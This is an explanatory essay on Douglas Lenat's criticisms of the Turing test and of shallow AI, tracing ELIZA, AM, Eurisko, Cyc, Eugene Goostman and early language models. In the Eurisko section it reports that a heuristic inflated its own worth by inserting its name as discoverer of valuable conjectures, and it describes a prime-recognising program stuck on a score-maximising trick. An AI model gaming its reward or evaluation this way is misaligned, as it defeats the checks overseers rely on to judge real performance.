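# Douglas Lenat's critique of the Turing test and of shallow AI

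## Programs that only appeared to work, 1966 to 1984

Douglas Lenat (1950–2023) was an American computer scientist. He spent the first ten years of his career on programs that make discoveries, and nearly forty more on Cyc, a project to write down common sense in formal logic. He was also a stubborn critic of his own field. He thought much of artificial intelligence had only a "veneer of intelligence", meaning that a program's output looked intelligent but the program lacked the knowledge that would have made it intelligent. He also thought the Turing test, the field's best-known yardstick, was a poor guide to building better programs.

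In the Turing test as people usually understand it, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must say which is which. The machine passes if judges can't reliably identify it. (Lenat read Alan Turing's 1950 version as a different game, in which the judge believes the players are a man and a woman.) Because the judge sees only the messages, a machine can pass by giving good replies, however it produces them. Lenat had reasons to distrust good replies, some from other people's programs and the more interesting ones from his own.

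### ELIZA and a table of primes

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist. The program scans the user's sentence for keywords, picks the highest-ranked one, and tries to match the sentence to that keyword's templates, which are patterns with gaps. It puts the words that fill the gaps into a ready-made reply, changing "my" to "your" and "I" to "you". If it finds no keyword, it uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

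In Lenat's example, a user tells ELIZA "My dog's mother died recently", and it replies "Tell me more about your mother". The program matches the keyword "mother" to a stored reply. Nothing in it represents the fact that a dog's mother is a dog, or what dying means. Most conversations don't expose this, because people talking to a therapist about a mother usually mean their own, and because users read sense into the program's replies.

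In 1973 Lenat and Cordell Green, later his thesis adviser at Stanford, tried to get a program to recognise prime numbers. The program got stuck on a trick, storing some small primes and answering "no" to every other number.

The trick scores well. Suppose the program stores the 25 primes below 100, and someone then tests it on every whole number up to some limit:

| Numbers tested | Primes among them | Primes missed | Correct answers |
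|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 25 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 168 | 143 | 85.7% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1,229 | 1,204 | 88.0% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 78,498 | 78,473 | 92.2% |

On numbers above 100, the program does exactly as well as one that always answers "no". After the first drop, its score rises slowly because primes get rarer, while the share of primes it recognises falls to 15% up to a thousand and 0.03% up to a million. The program has no concept of a prime, and the percentage of right answers is a bad way to find that out.

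The arithmetic also suggests why a program that proceeds by small improvements might never get beyond always answering "no". A first step towards the real concept is to recognize that all primes except 2 are odd. But a program that answers "yes" to every odd number gets 73 of the first hundred numbers right, while one that always answers "no" gets 75. Because this step lowers the score, a program that keeps only the changes that raise its score will discard it.

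### AM

Lenat's doctoral thesis of 1976 described a program that seemed to do far better. AM (for "Automated Mathematician") started with about a hundred sketchy concepts from elementary set theory, such as union, and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, about what to explore. The heuristics added small tasks to an agenda, each with reasons attached. One task might be to look for generalisations of primes because primes had turned out to be useful. AM repeatedly took the most promising task from the agenda and worked on it. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that in an hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including natural numbers and arithmetic, and the theorem that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. AM proposed such statements but did not prove them. The work won Lenat a major prize for young AI researchers in 1977.

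Then AM stopped finding much. Lenat took several years to work out why, and the answer changed his view of what AM had done. He explained the mechanism in *EURISKO* (1983). AM defined each concept by a small piece of code in the programming language Lisp, which tested whether something was an example of the concept. The code for "set of sets" checked that the thing was a set and that each of its members was also a set. To generalise the concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" in the code. The result tested for lists of lists, which are sensible mathematical objects. AM would then treat this as a new concept, look for examples, and continue from there.

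AM searched among small Lisp programs, and only indirectly among mathematical ideas. This worked because Lisp grew out of mathematics. Common mathematical functions are very short in it, and if the useful concepts are all short expressions, small changes to one will often produce another. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "more like a fluke". As AM built on its own results, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random changes to code that long mostly produce junk.

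He also thought AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little, because the program had started with the notion of a bag, a collection in which the same item can occur more than once. A bag is the natural way to represent the numbers that go into a sum or a product.

### Eurisko and the trillion-credit fleet

Lenat first thought that AM had run out of heuristics, so he set out to build a program, Eurisko, that would discover new ones. It treated heuristics like any other concepts, so other heuristics could examine and change them. For years the results were terrible. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, sometimes over a page of Lisp each, and changing such a large block of code almost always broke it. The results improved once Lenat split these blocks into many small labelled slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. He had built by hand a convenient language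 for heuristics, like the one mathematics already had in Lisp.

Eurisko became famous for winning a tournament of the wargame Traveller. Players spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under rules that filled more than a hundred pages. Most entrants brought about twenty large ships with enormous guns. Eurisko ran simulated battles for about 1,300 hours of computer time and settled on 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missiles. That fleet won in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played the game by hand.

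Lenat credited about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and said neither could have won alone. Every twelve hours or so he had gone through the program's output, thrown out the rules he thought wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He said that Eurisko had mostly found loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so that the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat thought it could explore such odd designs partly because it had no common sense about what a fleet should look like. That fits a little awkwardly with what he later concluded, though a game with artificial rules is an unusual case in which a lack of common sense can help.

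Lenat's program Eurisko gave every heuristic a worth, and one new heuristic rose almost at once to nearly the maximum of 999. Lenat found that whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. To prevent this kind of thing, he had to put a small part of the code where Eurisko couldn't modify it.

### The critics and the reply

In *AM*, a paper on research methods, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that much AI research consisted of large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content was unclear. Their example was Lenat's program AM. Lenat had described a very simple control structure, in which AM picks the top task and tries to carry it out, but some of the published rules didn't fit that description. Others used undefined phrases like "structurally similar", and one raised the priority of whatever the user had just mentioned.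 Much of the discovery could have happened in procedures that Lenat's thesis never explained.

In a reply drafted by 1982, Lenat agreed with the lesson his critics drew and only wished that they had picked another program. He conceded that they had guessed right about the untidier passages in his account. He also conceded that AM's code had closer to 150 rules than the 243 he had listed, and that some of the rules in the code were very big. But he held that the control structure was as simple as he had reported, and that the complications were in the rules.

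*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), which Lenat wrote with John Seely Brown of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, was the larger reply. Lenat and Brown focused on the link between Lisp and mathematics, and asked where the meaning of a program's discoveries "really resides". They conceded that any system that turns out enough short Lisp programs will produce some that an onlooker can read as mathematical concepts. This is uncomfortably close to ELIZA, whose users also supplied the interpretation. They argued in defence that the fit between language and subject is interesting in itself, and that researchers should look for other languages in which short random expressions tend to be useful. That seems a fair defence of the research, though not of the impression that AM had made. According to a retrospective account from the University of Edinburgh, very little later work built on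 AM's apparent breakthrough, apart from Lenat's own Eurisko.

Lenat later compared running such programs to releasing potential energy that their makers had stored up. Suppose a program rediscovers Kepler's law relating a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year. If someone gives it error-free data, selects distance and period as the relevant variables, and specifies that the answer is a simple formula with powers in it, that person has done most of Kepler's work before the program starts. The 1983 paper had already made a similar point, that a discovery program experimenting in a simulator built on Newton's physics might come up with Newton's laws, but not with Einstein's.

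In *Lenat's AM program*, a 1987 message to an AI mailing list, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich counted three explanations of AM's performance, none of which anyone had rigorously tested. In his thesis, Lenat credited the heuristics and blamed the later stall on the lack of new ones. In their paper, he and Brown credited the representation. In 1987, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, wrote that the programs had lacked "a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine", meaning the things that everybody knows.

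Dietterich suspected that all three were wrong. He guessed that AM's operations for making new concepts happened to produce a high proportion of interesting ones, so even a blind search would do reasonably well. As evidence he pointed to a brute-force program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, which had found addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms without touching the internal code of the starting concepts. If he was right, AM's success is little evidence for the value of heuristics or Lisp, and its stall is weak evidence that discovery programs need to know about the everyday world.

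### Measles in a car, and the start of Cyc

Expert systems were the commercial hope of AI in the early 1980s. An expert system answers questions in one field by applying if-then rules collected from specialists. Mycin, the standard example, advised doctors on bacterial infections. Such programs could be good at their one job, but Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that the rules often came with no statement of where they stopped applying. Mycin did well as long as the doctor using it had common sense and knew what the program was for.

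Lenat illustrated the problem with a program for diagnosing skin diseases. If someone describes a rusted car to it, answering its questions truthfully, it diagnoses measles, a mistake that a person with no medical training would have caught. The diagnosis follows from the program's rules, which treat discoloured spots on a body as a sign of disease. No rule restricts the patients to living things, because no dermatologist would have thought to mention it. This weakness, usually called brittleness, means that a program fails absurdly, and without detecting the error, just outside the cases it was built for.

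Adding a rule about cars wouldn't help much, since the next user might describe a leopard or a carpet. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) named brittleness as one of the two great limits on large software, the other being the human labour needed to build it. Programs that learn, read or write other programs were more elegant alternatives to that labour, and Lenat had tried some of these approaches. Lenat and colleagues argued that, after decades of work, each approach had trouble growing beyond small cases because it lacked a large base of knowledge about the real world.

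A program needs to know a great deal before it can learn much, but it was supposed to gain its knowledge by learning. To get around this, Lenat proposed that people enter the first large stock of knowledge by hand. He took the idea to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas, where work on Cyc began in 1984. Cyc was meant to hold the general knowledge that people assume everyone has and so almost never write down, such as the fact that water falls out of a glass turned upside down.

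## The case against the Turing test, 2006 to 2016

By 2006 Lenat's team had put more than 750 person-years into Cyc, and passing the Turing test had never been the aim. On 27 March that year Lenat gave a talk at a Stanford symposium about what had become of AI. His audience included active researchers and others who had given up or moved on. He turned the talk into an essay, *The Voice of the Turtle* (2008), which he asked people to read as a record of a discussion with friends, not as a scholarly article. It starts with a little of what he called "whining about the Turing Test", then lists things that had held the field back. He made the same case at more length in a chapter for *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009), edited by Epstein, Roberts and Beber.

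Lenat's main complaint in these two pieces is that the test demands things that have little to do with intelligence. The more common complaint, that a program can pass by using tricks, became explicit in his 2016 article.

### A man, a woman and a machine

Turing's 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", opens with a party game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room. Both claim to be the woman, and the judge has to pick the real one. Turing then replaces the man with a machine.

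On Lenat's reading, nobody tells the judge about the swap, so the judge keeps asking about things like stocking sizes. Suppose men fool the judge 30% of the time. A machine that does equally well over many rounds has passed, and Lenat concluded that it would be at least as smart as a typical man. (He picked 30% for illustration. Turing's similar figure was a forecast that by 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.)

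Later versions of the test dropped gender and asked the judge to tell a person from a machine. Lenat blamed political correctness and wrote that Turing never intended the change. He thought it made the test vastly harder, because the judge can now ask about any human experience, such as the taste of beer or the feel of air conditioning. The cognitive scientist Robert French proposed an especially hard question of this kind. The judge asks the player to put his nose against the screen, and checks the answers against what is known about the blind spots in human eyes. A brilliant machine without eyes could easily get this wrong.

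Lenat describes the opening of Turing's paper fairly, but his reading doesn't fit the rest of it well. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two large numbers and a chess move, none of which would help anyone tell a man from a woman. A few pages in, Turing restates the problem with a machine as one player and a man in the woman's place. He never says in the paper that the judge must not know about the machine. In a 1952 radio discussion, he described a version in which a machine has to pass for a man in front of a jury, which Epstein and colleagues note closely resembles the modern contests. Turing dropped gender himself within two years, so political correctness is a poor explanation for the change.

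*The Trouble with the Turing Test*, published in The New Atlantis, gives a reading that keeps the man and the woman but uses them only to set the standard. A machine passes if judges confuse it with a person as often as they confuse men with women. This reading explains why Turing opened with the man and the woman, and it also means the judge was looking for machines all along.

Lenat's complaint about the test as people now run it matters more than which version Turing intended. Even if Turing intended the harder version, it could still be a bad target.

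### Getting things wrong in the right way

Lenat's chapter lists three things a machine needs to pass the Turing test. The first two are the ability to handle ordinary language and enough knowledge not to make a fool of itself. He thought the first depended mostly on the second. For example, "Every American has a president" means that they all share one, while "Every American has a mother" doesn't, and a reader can't tell the difference from grammar alone. He wanted Cyc to have both abilities regardless of the test.

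Lenat's objection was to the third requirement, that the machine also copy what he called translogical behaviour, the illogical but predictable judgements and mistakes that most people make. For example, a pupil working out 93 − 25 can't take 5 from 3, so he borrows a ten and correctly gets 13 − 5 = 8 for the units. But he forgets that the 9 has become an 8, works out 9 − 2 = 7 for the tens, and answers 78 instead of 68. A judge will attribute 78 to a careless person, but not a random wrong answer such as 4 or 1,000.

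Another example concerns probability. Most people think "Fred smokes and just got lung cancer" is likelier than "Fred just got lung cancer". It can't be, since everyone who fits the first description also fits the second. In symbols, with C for cancer and S for smoking:

P(C and S) = P(C) × P(S given C) ≤ P(C)

If 10 men in a group have just got lung cancer and 8 of them smoke, 8 men fit the description "smokes and has just got lung cancer" and 10 fit "has just got lung cancer." People who call the first description more likely may be answering a different question, whether smoking makes cancer more likely, which it does. Whatever the reason for their choice, a machine that gives the logically correct answer looks less human.

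A harder case in the chapter comes from university admissions. Can every department accept a larger share of its female applicants than of its male ones while the university as a whole accepts a smaller share of women? Most people say no. Lenat gave percentages for an imaginary university with two departments, and the following numbers of applicants reproduce them:

| Department | Men accepted | Women accepted |
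|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 384 of 800 (48%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Art History | 12 of 100 (12%) | 420 of 1,500 (28%) |
| Both together | 396 of 900 (44%) | 480 of 1,600 (30%) |

Women are admitted at a higher rate than men in each department but at a lower rate overall, because most of them apply to the department that rejects most applicants. Lenat's ideal Turing test contestant would have to work this out but still claim it was impossible in order to pass as human.

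Many people, including statisticians, answer such questions correctly, so a correct answer alone should not mark someone as a machine. One of Lenat's figures allows a rough estimate of how much a judge could learn. Someone's $100,000 investment has shrunk to $10,000, and there is a rumour that the company is about to fail. Asked what they would do, 85% of people leave the money there, though even more would refuse to put a fresh $10,000 into the same company. If a machine always gives the consistent answer and 15% of people do, the machine is about 6.7 times as likely as a person to give it. For three independent questions of this sort, the ratio would be nearly 300. The true figure must be lower, since people who get one right probably tend to get the others right too. But a clever judge would not need many questions, and to that extent Lenat's worry is sound.

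Lenat was wrong to suggest that Turing's original game did not require a machine to fake human weaknesses. In Turing's own example, the machine pauses for about half a minute before adding 34,957 and 70,764, and its answer is 100 too low. Turing also wrote that the machine would make deliberate arithmetical mistakes to confuse the judge.

Organisers of real contests have run into the same problem. The psychologist Robert Epstein directed the first Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest that began in 1991. By his account, the planning committee spent months debating whether programs could imitate human typing, including misspellings and backspacing. Committee member Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA, was among those who called the question trivial and irrelevant. The committee left the decision to the programmers. According to Lenat, some programs in the January 2000 contest gave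 themselves away at once by typing too fast.

### Whether to build the mistakes in

Lenat opposed trying to build a machine that could pass the Turing test, mainly because he thought it would waste effort. Nobody buys a pocket calculator that adds as slowly and as badly as a person. To pass the test, a machine has to match people both at what they do well and at what they do badly. A useful machine would match people at what they do well and beat them at what they do badly, and so amplify its user's intelligence. He thought contest entries were so dismal partly because most researchers had sensibly chosen to build useful machines instead.

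He allowed a few exceptions, such as programs that treat mental illness or keep people company. A program that deals with human errors does need to know about them. In *Why "AI" is Only Half the Answer* (2018), a talk for petroleum engineers, Lenat showed how Cyc could use such knowledge in teaching algebra. A pupil has to solve 11x − 34 = 10 and correctly reaches 11x = 44. The answer is 4, but a pupil who subtracts the 11 instead of dividing by it gets 33. One who also borrows in every subtraction, needed or not, calculates 14 − 1 = 13 for the units and 3 − 1 = 2 for the tens, and writes 213. Cyc predicted that some pupils would answer 213, and some did. A tutor that can trace the wrong answer to those two habits can correct them without having to make the mistakes itself.

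In the 2008 essay, Lenat complained that some researchers treated the test as a "holy relic" while others had given up on human-level AI altogether. He thought the first group was pursuing the wrong goal. He also thought the second group was wrong to give up, because a program with broad human knowledge would make almost every application less brittle. He expected such a program to pass the test eventually, as a by-product. An AI that had gone well beyond human ability could pretend to forget things and type slowly, and could explain any remaining gaps by claiming to be blind or to have amnesia.

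Lenat wasn't alone in wanting to drop the imitation. In "Turing Test Considered Harmful" (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford took Turing to have meant the game literally, as a definite goal for research, and thought that researchers should stop pursuing it. French, in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), proposed that people accept the computer as a valid partner in conversation, a sophisticated source of information, without asking it to pass for human. He and Lenat agreed about the test much more than about what should come next. French saw promise in machines fast enough to analyse the huge quantities of newly available data, such as a sound and video record of 85% of a child's waking life up to age three. Lenat thought that too many researchers were already relying on data in place of knowledge.

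### Eugene Goostman, aged 13

In June 2014 the organisers of a contest at the University of Reading declared that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Science (2015) reported that the chatbot had fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. The program played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for bad English and for not knowing things. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "a parlor trick".

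Lenat had imagined a superhuman AI using a story of this kind to hide its last few gaps, but Goostman's programmers showed that such a story could work for a program with hardly any intelligence.

Lenat found similar material in ALICE, an older chatbot that Richard Wallace had built and entered for the Loebner Prize, and showed a transcript of it from a contest. ALICE works much like ELIZA but has a far larger stock of patterns. On his slides about ELIZA, Lenat noted how much such a program relies on people treating it as a person and on patients' respect for doctors. These are facts about the user, and they affect the result of any test that depends on the user's impression.

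In Lenat's view, the Turing test is both too hard and too easy. A capable machine can fail because the test demands irrelevant human quirks, while an unintelligent chatbot can pass by bluffing.

Judges made both kinds of error at the first Loebner contest. Ten judges ranked eight terminals by how human they seemed, with each conversation restricted to one topic. Five judges took the best program for a person. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", which made nonsense easy to forgive. Three judges took a woman discussing Shakespeare for a computer, and at least one of them decided that no human could know so much about him. Despite these errors, no program ranked as high as any of the humans, so the method worked on average.

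The two faults mostly arise with different judges, though. Lenat's worry about human quirks applies to a clever judge with plenty of time, who knows the psychology literature and is trying to detect a machine. Goostman depended on judges who had five minutes and were perhaps inclined to be kind. This is also a problem for the original imitation game as Lenat understood it. A judge who doesn't know that a machine might be playing is less likely to catch a capable machine with questions about blind spots, but is also less likely to catch an unintelligent one. In the chapter just before Lenat's, Mark Humphrys describes his chatbot MGonz, which talked online to people who didn't expect a program. He says it was no more intelligent than ELIZA and attributes part of its success to surprise.

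One argument for keeping the test is that it is hard. Programmers can prepare for a benchmark with a fixed type of question, but a judge can ask about anything and follow up on a weak answer. If Goostman can pass after five minutes with an ordinary judge, the obvious remedy is a longer conversation with a better judge. This seems a good reply to the complaint about tricks, but it worsens the problem behind Lenat's other complaint, because a better judge will ask about Fred's lung cancer.

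In *I-athlon*, Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016) mention rewarding rational behaviour instead of humanlike behaviour as a possible solution. The machine could then say that the admissions figures are possible. They still think the test relies too heavily on language and subjective judgement, and makes gradual progress hard to measure.

Rapaport (2026) defends Turing on different grounds, arguing that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent. He may well be right about how people will treat machines, but his argument doesn't help much with Lenat's question of what researchers should try to build.

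### What would Turing say?

Goostman's win annoyed enough people that about 50 researchers met in Austin in January 2015 to plan replacements for the Turing test. Lenat attended, and told Nautilus for *Goodbye, Turing Test; Bring on the Turing Decathlon* that the test "only tests one narrow sliver of human intelligence". He preferred the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which divides intelligence into separate abilities. The group agreed that measuring several abilities would take several tests. One proposal, jokingly called the IKEA Challenge, would have a robot read assembly instructions and hold the right part in place while a human teammate turned the screw.

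The "narrow sliver" remark is a little hard to reconcile with Lenat's earlier complaint that the judge could ask about the whole of human experience. Perhaps he meant that the judge can raise any subject but gets only text back. A machine can, for example, describe putting a shelf together without being able to do it.

The meeting led to a special issue of a journal the following year. Marcus, Rossi and Veloso introduced it in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2016), where they called the test "highly gameable", at least as people usually ran it. Lenat contributed *WWTS (What Would Turing Say?)* (2016), in which he called the imitation game a brilliant early proposal that was still compelling despite its flaws. He wanted a good "Is it AI yet?" test more than ever, because so many researchers were pursuing "shallow processing of big data". He compared them to the man in the old joke who looks for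 his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. So he asked what test Turing would propose if he were alive.

Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, had already asked much the same question in *What Question Would Turing Pose Today?* (2012), and thought Turing would probably choose a very different test. Most of the other articles in the 2016 issue either proposed particular tests or discussed how to design them. Marcus and colleagues describe Lenat's article as concentrating on people and machines working together, and on the superhuman intelligence they might develop jointly. This focus follows from his earlier view that AI should amplify human intelligence. It may also be closer to Turing's own thinking than it first seems. Sterrett, in *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence*, complains that philosophers have mostly argued over a single point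 in the 1950 paper and neglected Turing's broader thinking about how human and machine intelligence relate.

Measuring a machine by how well a person performs with it doesn't show how much intelligence the machine contributed, since a calculator also improves a person's performance. Lenat had faced this problem decades earlier, when he had to divide the credit for the Traveller victories between himself and Eurisko.

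## The case against shallow AI, 2008 to 2023

After his complaints about the Turing test in *The Voice of the Turtle*, Lenat listed twelve reasons why "real AI" had not arrived. Four of them make up most of his argument. He argued that researchers kept replacing hard problems with easy ones that looked similar, and that they watered down the goal of understanding language. Users were content to "live without it". Programs also still lacked a base of general knowledge to fall back on, which he had started Cyc to provide.

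### Bolts filed to a point

Lenat's example of a replaced problem comes from robotics. Putting a bolt into a hole is hard for a robot arm because the bolt jams against the rim if the arm is slightly off. Researchers filed the end of the bolt to a point, which let it slide in even when the aim was poor. The demonstration worked, but the robot was no better at handling ordinary bolts.

Pointed bolts are fine in a factory, where changing the parts may well be cheaper than improving the robot. Lenat objects to counting the result as progress on the original problem, which is an easy mistake because the robot looks equally skilful either way.

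In an interview for the podcast Voices in AI around 2019, the host Byron Reese told Lenat that he had asked two voice assistants who designed the American flag. One answered Betsy Ross and the other Robert Heft. Reese had worked out that the first answer was about the flag of 1776 and the second about the flag with 50 stars. Lenat called what the assistants did "string processing", since they were in effect looking for sentences of the form "X designed the U.S. flag". A program that understood the question could have asked Reese which flag he meant.

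Users make up for the reasoning that search engines lack by doing it themselves, and after a while they stop noticing. In *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough* (2017), Lenat described asking Google how tall the President of the United States was when Donald Trump was born. He got 37 million hits, and none that he looked at gave the answer, though nearly all gave Trump's date of birth. He then asked who was President on that date, learned it was Harry Truman, and asked for Truman's height. Google had every fact he needed but didn't combine them. Lenat added that years of using search engines had trained him never to ask the first question.

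### What a reader has to know

Lenat had a strict standard for whether a program understood a text. A theorem prover, which is software that mechanically derives the consequences of logical statements, should be able to use the program's representation of the text to answer any question a human reader could.

Even very short texts can be hard to understand without knowledge of the world. In his 2018 talk, Lenat compared "The pen is in the box" with "The box is in the pen". The first pen is for writing, while the second is probably an enclosure for animals or small children. The sentences have the same grammar, so a reader picks the right meaning by knowing roughly how big these things are, and that big things don't fit into smaller ones.

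Lenat's 2017 article has a better example. In "Fred was mad at Sam because he stole his lunch", Sam is the thief. Replacing "because" with "so" makes Fred the thief. Lenat aimed this at linguists who might say that "he" refers to the nearest name, which is Sam in both versions. The changed word shows whether the theft came before or after the anger, but the reader still has to know that people get angry at thieves and that angry people take revenge. Lenat then added "Their teacher just sighed", from which the reader can infer that Fred and Sam are pupils in the same class, that they brought their lunches to school, and that they have probably done this before.

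ELIZA fails Lenat's standard because its templates contain nothing a theorem prover could use. But the standard assumes part of his own solution, since it would also fail a program that answered every question about Fred and Sam correctly but contained nothing a theorem prover could read. Lenat could reply that correct answers to a few questions prove little, as he had learned from his prime-number program. That would justify asking more questions, but not necessarily requiring logic.

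### Why Jack smiles

The 2018 talk also shows the kind of reasoning Lenat wanted. Jack watches his daughter take her first step, and a moment later his expression changes. Is he smiling? In outline, the proof goes like this:

| Conclusion | Rule |
|---|---|
| Jack is the girl's parent | If someone is your daughter, you are her parent |
| Jack loves her | Parents love their children |
| Jack believes she has taken her first step | People believe what they see |
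| Jack believes she has reached a milestone | Taking a first step is a milestone |
| Jack is happy | People are happy when they believe that someone they love has reached a milestone |
| Jack is smiling | People are happy if and only if they are smiling |

The prover starts by assuming that nobody is smiling, and the last line contradicts this. (The fourth line needs a little more than its rule, because Jack himself has to realise that a first step is a milestone.)

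The last rule is false as written. In symbols it is

∀h (happy(h) ⇔ smiling(h))

which means that everyone who is happy is smiling and everyone who is smiling is happy. A waiter who smiles at a rude customer is one counterexample, and a contented person reading a book is another. The proof only needs the half of the rule that leads from happiness to smiling. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, used just that half when they retold the story, but the contented reader is still an exception to it.

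Cyc handles exceptions by treating nearly all its rules as true by default. It collects arguments for and against each possible answer, then uses other rules to choose between them, such as one that prefers specific arguments to general ones. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, Fred is a Spaniard, so he probably speaks Spanish at home. But he lives in Vitoria, and if most people there speak Basque, Cyc prefers the more specific argument that he probably speaks Basque. (In the real Vitoria, most people speak Spanish.) Cyc could handle Jack in the same way. If a dentist had just numbed his face, a rule about numb faces should override the rule about happy people. But someone must have written a rule that covers numb faces, or Cyc will conclude that Jack is smiling.

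Cyc also sorts its statements into contexts, about 10,000 of which have names. This lets it store both the statement that there are Jedi in *Star Wars* and the statement that there are none in the real world without a contradiction. In a 2021 interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, Lenat said that giving up on consistency across the whole system was one of his team's hardest lessons and took them about five years.

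Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long arguments are a further difficulty. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all n steps are right is 0.99ⁿ. That is 94% for six steps but only 37% for a hundred, and Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. The real risk of error must be lower if many of those steps are definitions or arithmetic.

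### Half a brain

By 2018 Lenat's main target was deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In *Not Good As Gold*, he compared such programs to a person whose left brain hemisphere doesn't work, and asked who would let that person make decisions about their family's health or savings. In his picture, the right hemisphere spots patterns and the left one reasons slowly, step by step. Real hemispheres don't divide the work so neatly, but he mostly used them as a metaphor. In *What AI Can Learn From Romeo & Juliet* (2019), he proposed calling the programs "Artificial Animal Intelligences", because most animals use their whole brains for quick pattern recognition.

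Lenat's practical objections were that these systems could not explain their answers, needed a lot of data, and made mistakes that no human would make. The first objection was partly personal. Around 1980, doctors told Lenat and his wife that their baby daughter had meningitis, but could not meaningfully explain why they thought so. Ted Shortliffe, a colleague at Stanford, had built the expert system Mycin, so they entered her case. Mycin gave the same diagnosis and recommended the same treatment, but also listed the reasons step by step. Lenat told Lex Fridman that this made all the difference.

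An explanation of this kind lets a person find a bad step in the reasoning, but it doesn't make the answer right. The program that diagnosed measles in a rusted car could have listed its steps just as clearly. Lenat also valued such explanations because an expert who sees where the reasoning went wrong can supply the missing rule.

When Watson, the IBM computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was asked about a 16th-century Italian politician, it answered Ronald Reagan. Lenat used this as an example of an inhuman mistake. He said most Americans would have got the question wrong, but none would have said Reagan. He wanted to replace the Turing test with a battery of tests that would count such mistakes against a machine, along with running out of answers when someone keeps asking "why?" and failing to argue both sides of a question. He had objected to the Turing test partly because it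 rewards human mistakes. The new tests would not require mistakes, but any that a machine made should be ones a sane person might make.

### Plausible but not necessarily correct

Lenat's last paper, written with Gary Marcus and dated 31 July 2023, applied the argument to language models. Lenat and Marcus wrote that developers train these models to produce text that is "plausible" but not necessarily "correct".

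They had plenty of examples from the chatbots of the time. A doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer got a reference to an article that did not exist, complete with a real journal and real authors' names. A court sanctioned lawyers who had cited six cases that ChatGPT had made up. Other researchers had found that the models' answers about whether a number is prime could change from one month to the next. ChatGPT told Lenat and Marcus that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. It also gave a wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. (Later models are much more capable, so these failures are evidence about early 2023.)

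Lenat thought that text was a poor source of common sense because people rarely write it down. For example, nobody bothers to say that Putin thinks cats can breathe, because everyone knows it. Lenat told Fridman that a web search finds more mentions of water flowing uphill than downhill, because writers use water flowing uphill as a metaphor for something unlikely.

This is a good reason to think that a program can't look up common sense, but a weaker reason to think that it can't learn common sense from text. To build Cyc, Lenat's staff took ordinary passages and asked what the writer had assumed. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the head belongs to the horse, but if "head" is replaced with "roof", the roof belongs to the barn. From this the staff wrote down that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then made the statements as general as they could. The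 staff already knew about horses, but if the choice of words reveals so much about what writers know, a statistical system might also pick up some of that knowledge from enough sentences.

Lenat and Marcus list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. Several are kinds of reasoning: deduction, induction, analogy, and abduction, which is inference to the best explanation, such as guessing that it's raining when someone comes in dripping wet. The machine should revise its conclusions when it learns something new, and weigh arguments for and against. It should understand words like "every" and "some", nested beliefs and hopes, and the context in which a statement is true. It should be able to explain itself, model what other people know, judge the limits of its own knowledge, and follow ethical principles that anyone affected can inspect. It also needs broad knowledge and enough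 speed, language, and perception for the job. The list doesn't include copying human error rates and delays, as one would expect from Lenat's view of the Turing test.

These abilities are all useful, but the list isn't neutral, because it includes some that Cyc's builders had worked on for decades, such as reasoning across contexts. Lenat and Marcus say that language models struggled with most of the 16, but they give examples instead of measurements, and they don't score Cyc on the list either.

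### Cyc as the remedy

The main objection to Lenat's argument is that his own remedy had taken decades and there was little public evidence that it worked. His criticism of shallow AI could still be right even if his remedy was wrong.

Early in 1984 Lenat asked about half a dozen people, including Marvin Minsky and Allen Newell, how many pieces of common sense a program would need. They all arrived at about a million, by different routes. Lenat recalled that one of them assumed people can store perhaps one thing in long-term memory every 30 seconds, and worked out how many that makes by the age of ten. With 16 waking hours a day the answer is about seven million, so either the calculation was wrong or Lenat misremembered it. His team took five or six years to realise they needed tens of millions of pieces.

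Lenat gave these figures at various times:

| Year | Pieces of knowledge | Work and money |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 (estimate) | about 1 million | 100 to 200 person-years |
| 2008 | | 900 person-years |
| 2017 | 15 million | |
| 2018 | 24.5 million | 1,000 person-years and $120 million, plus 1,000 person-years by collaborators |
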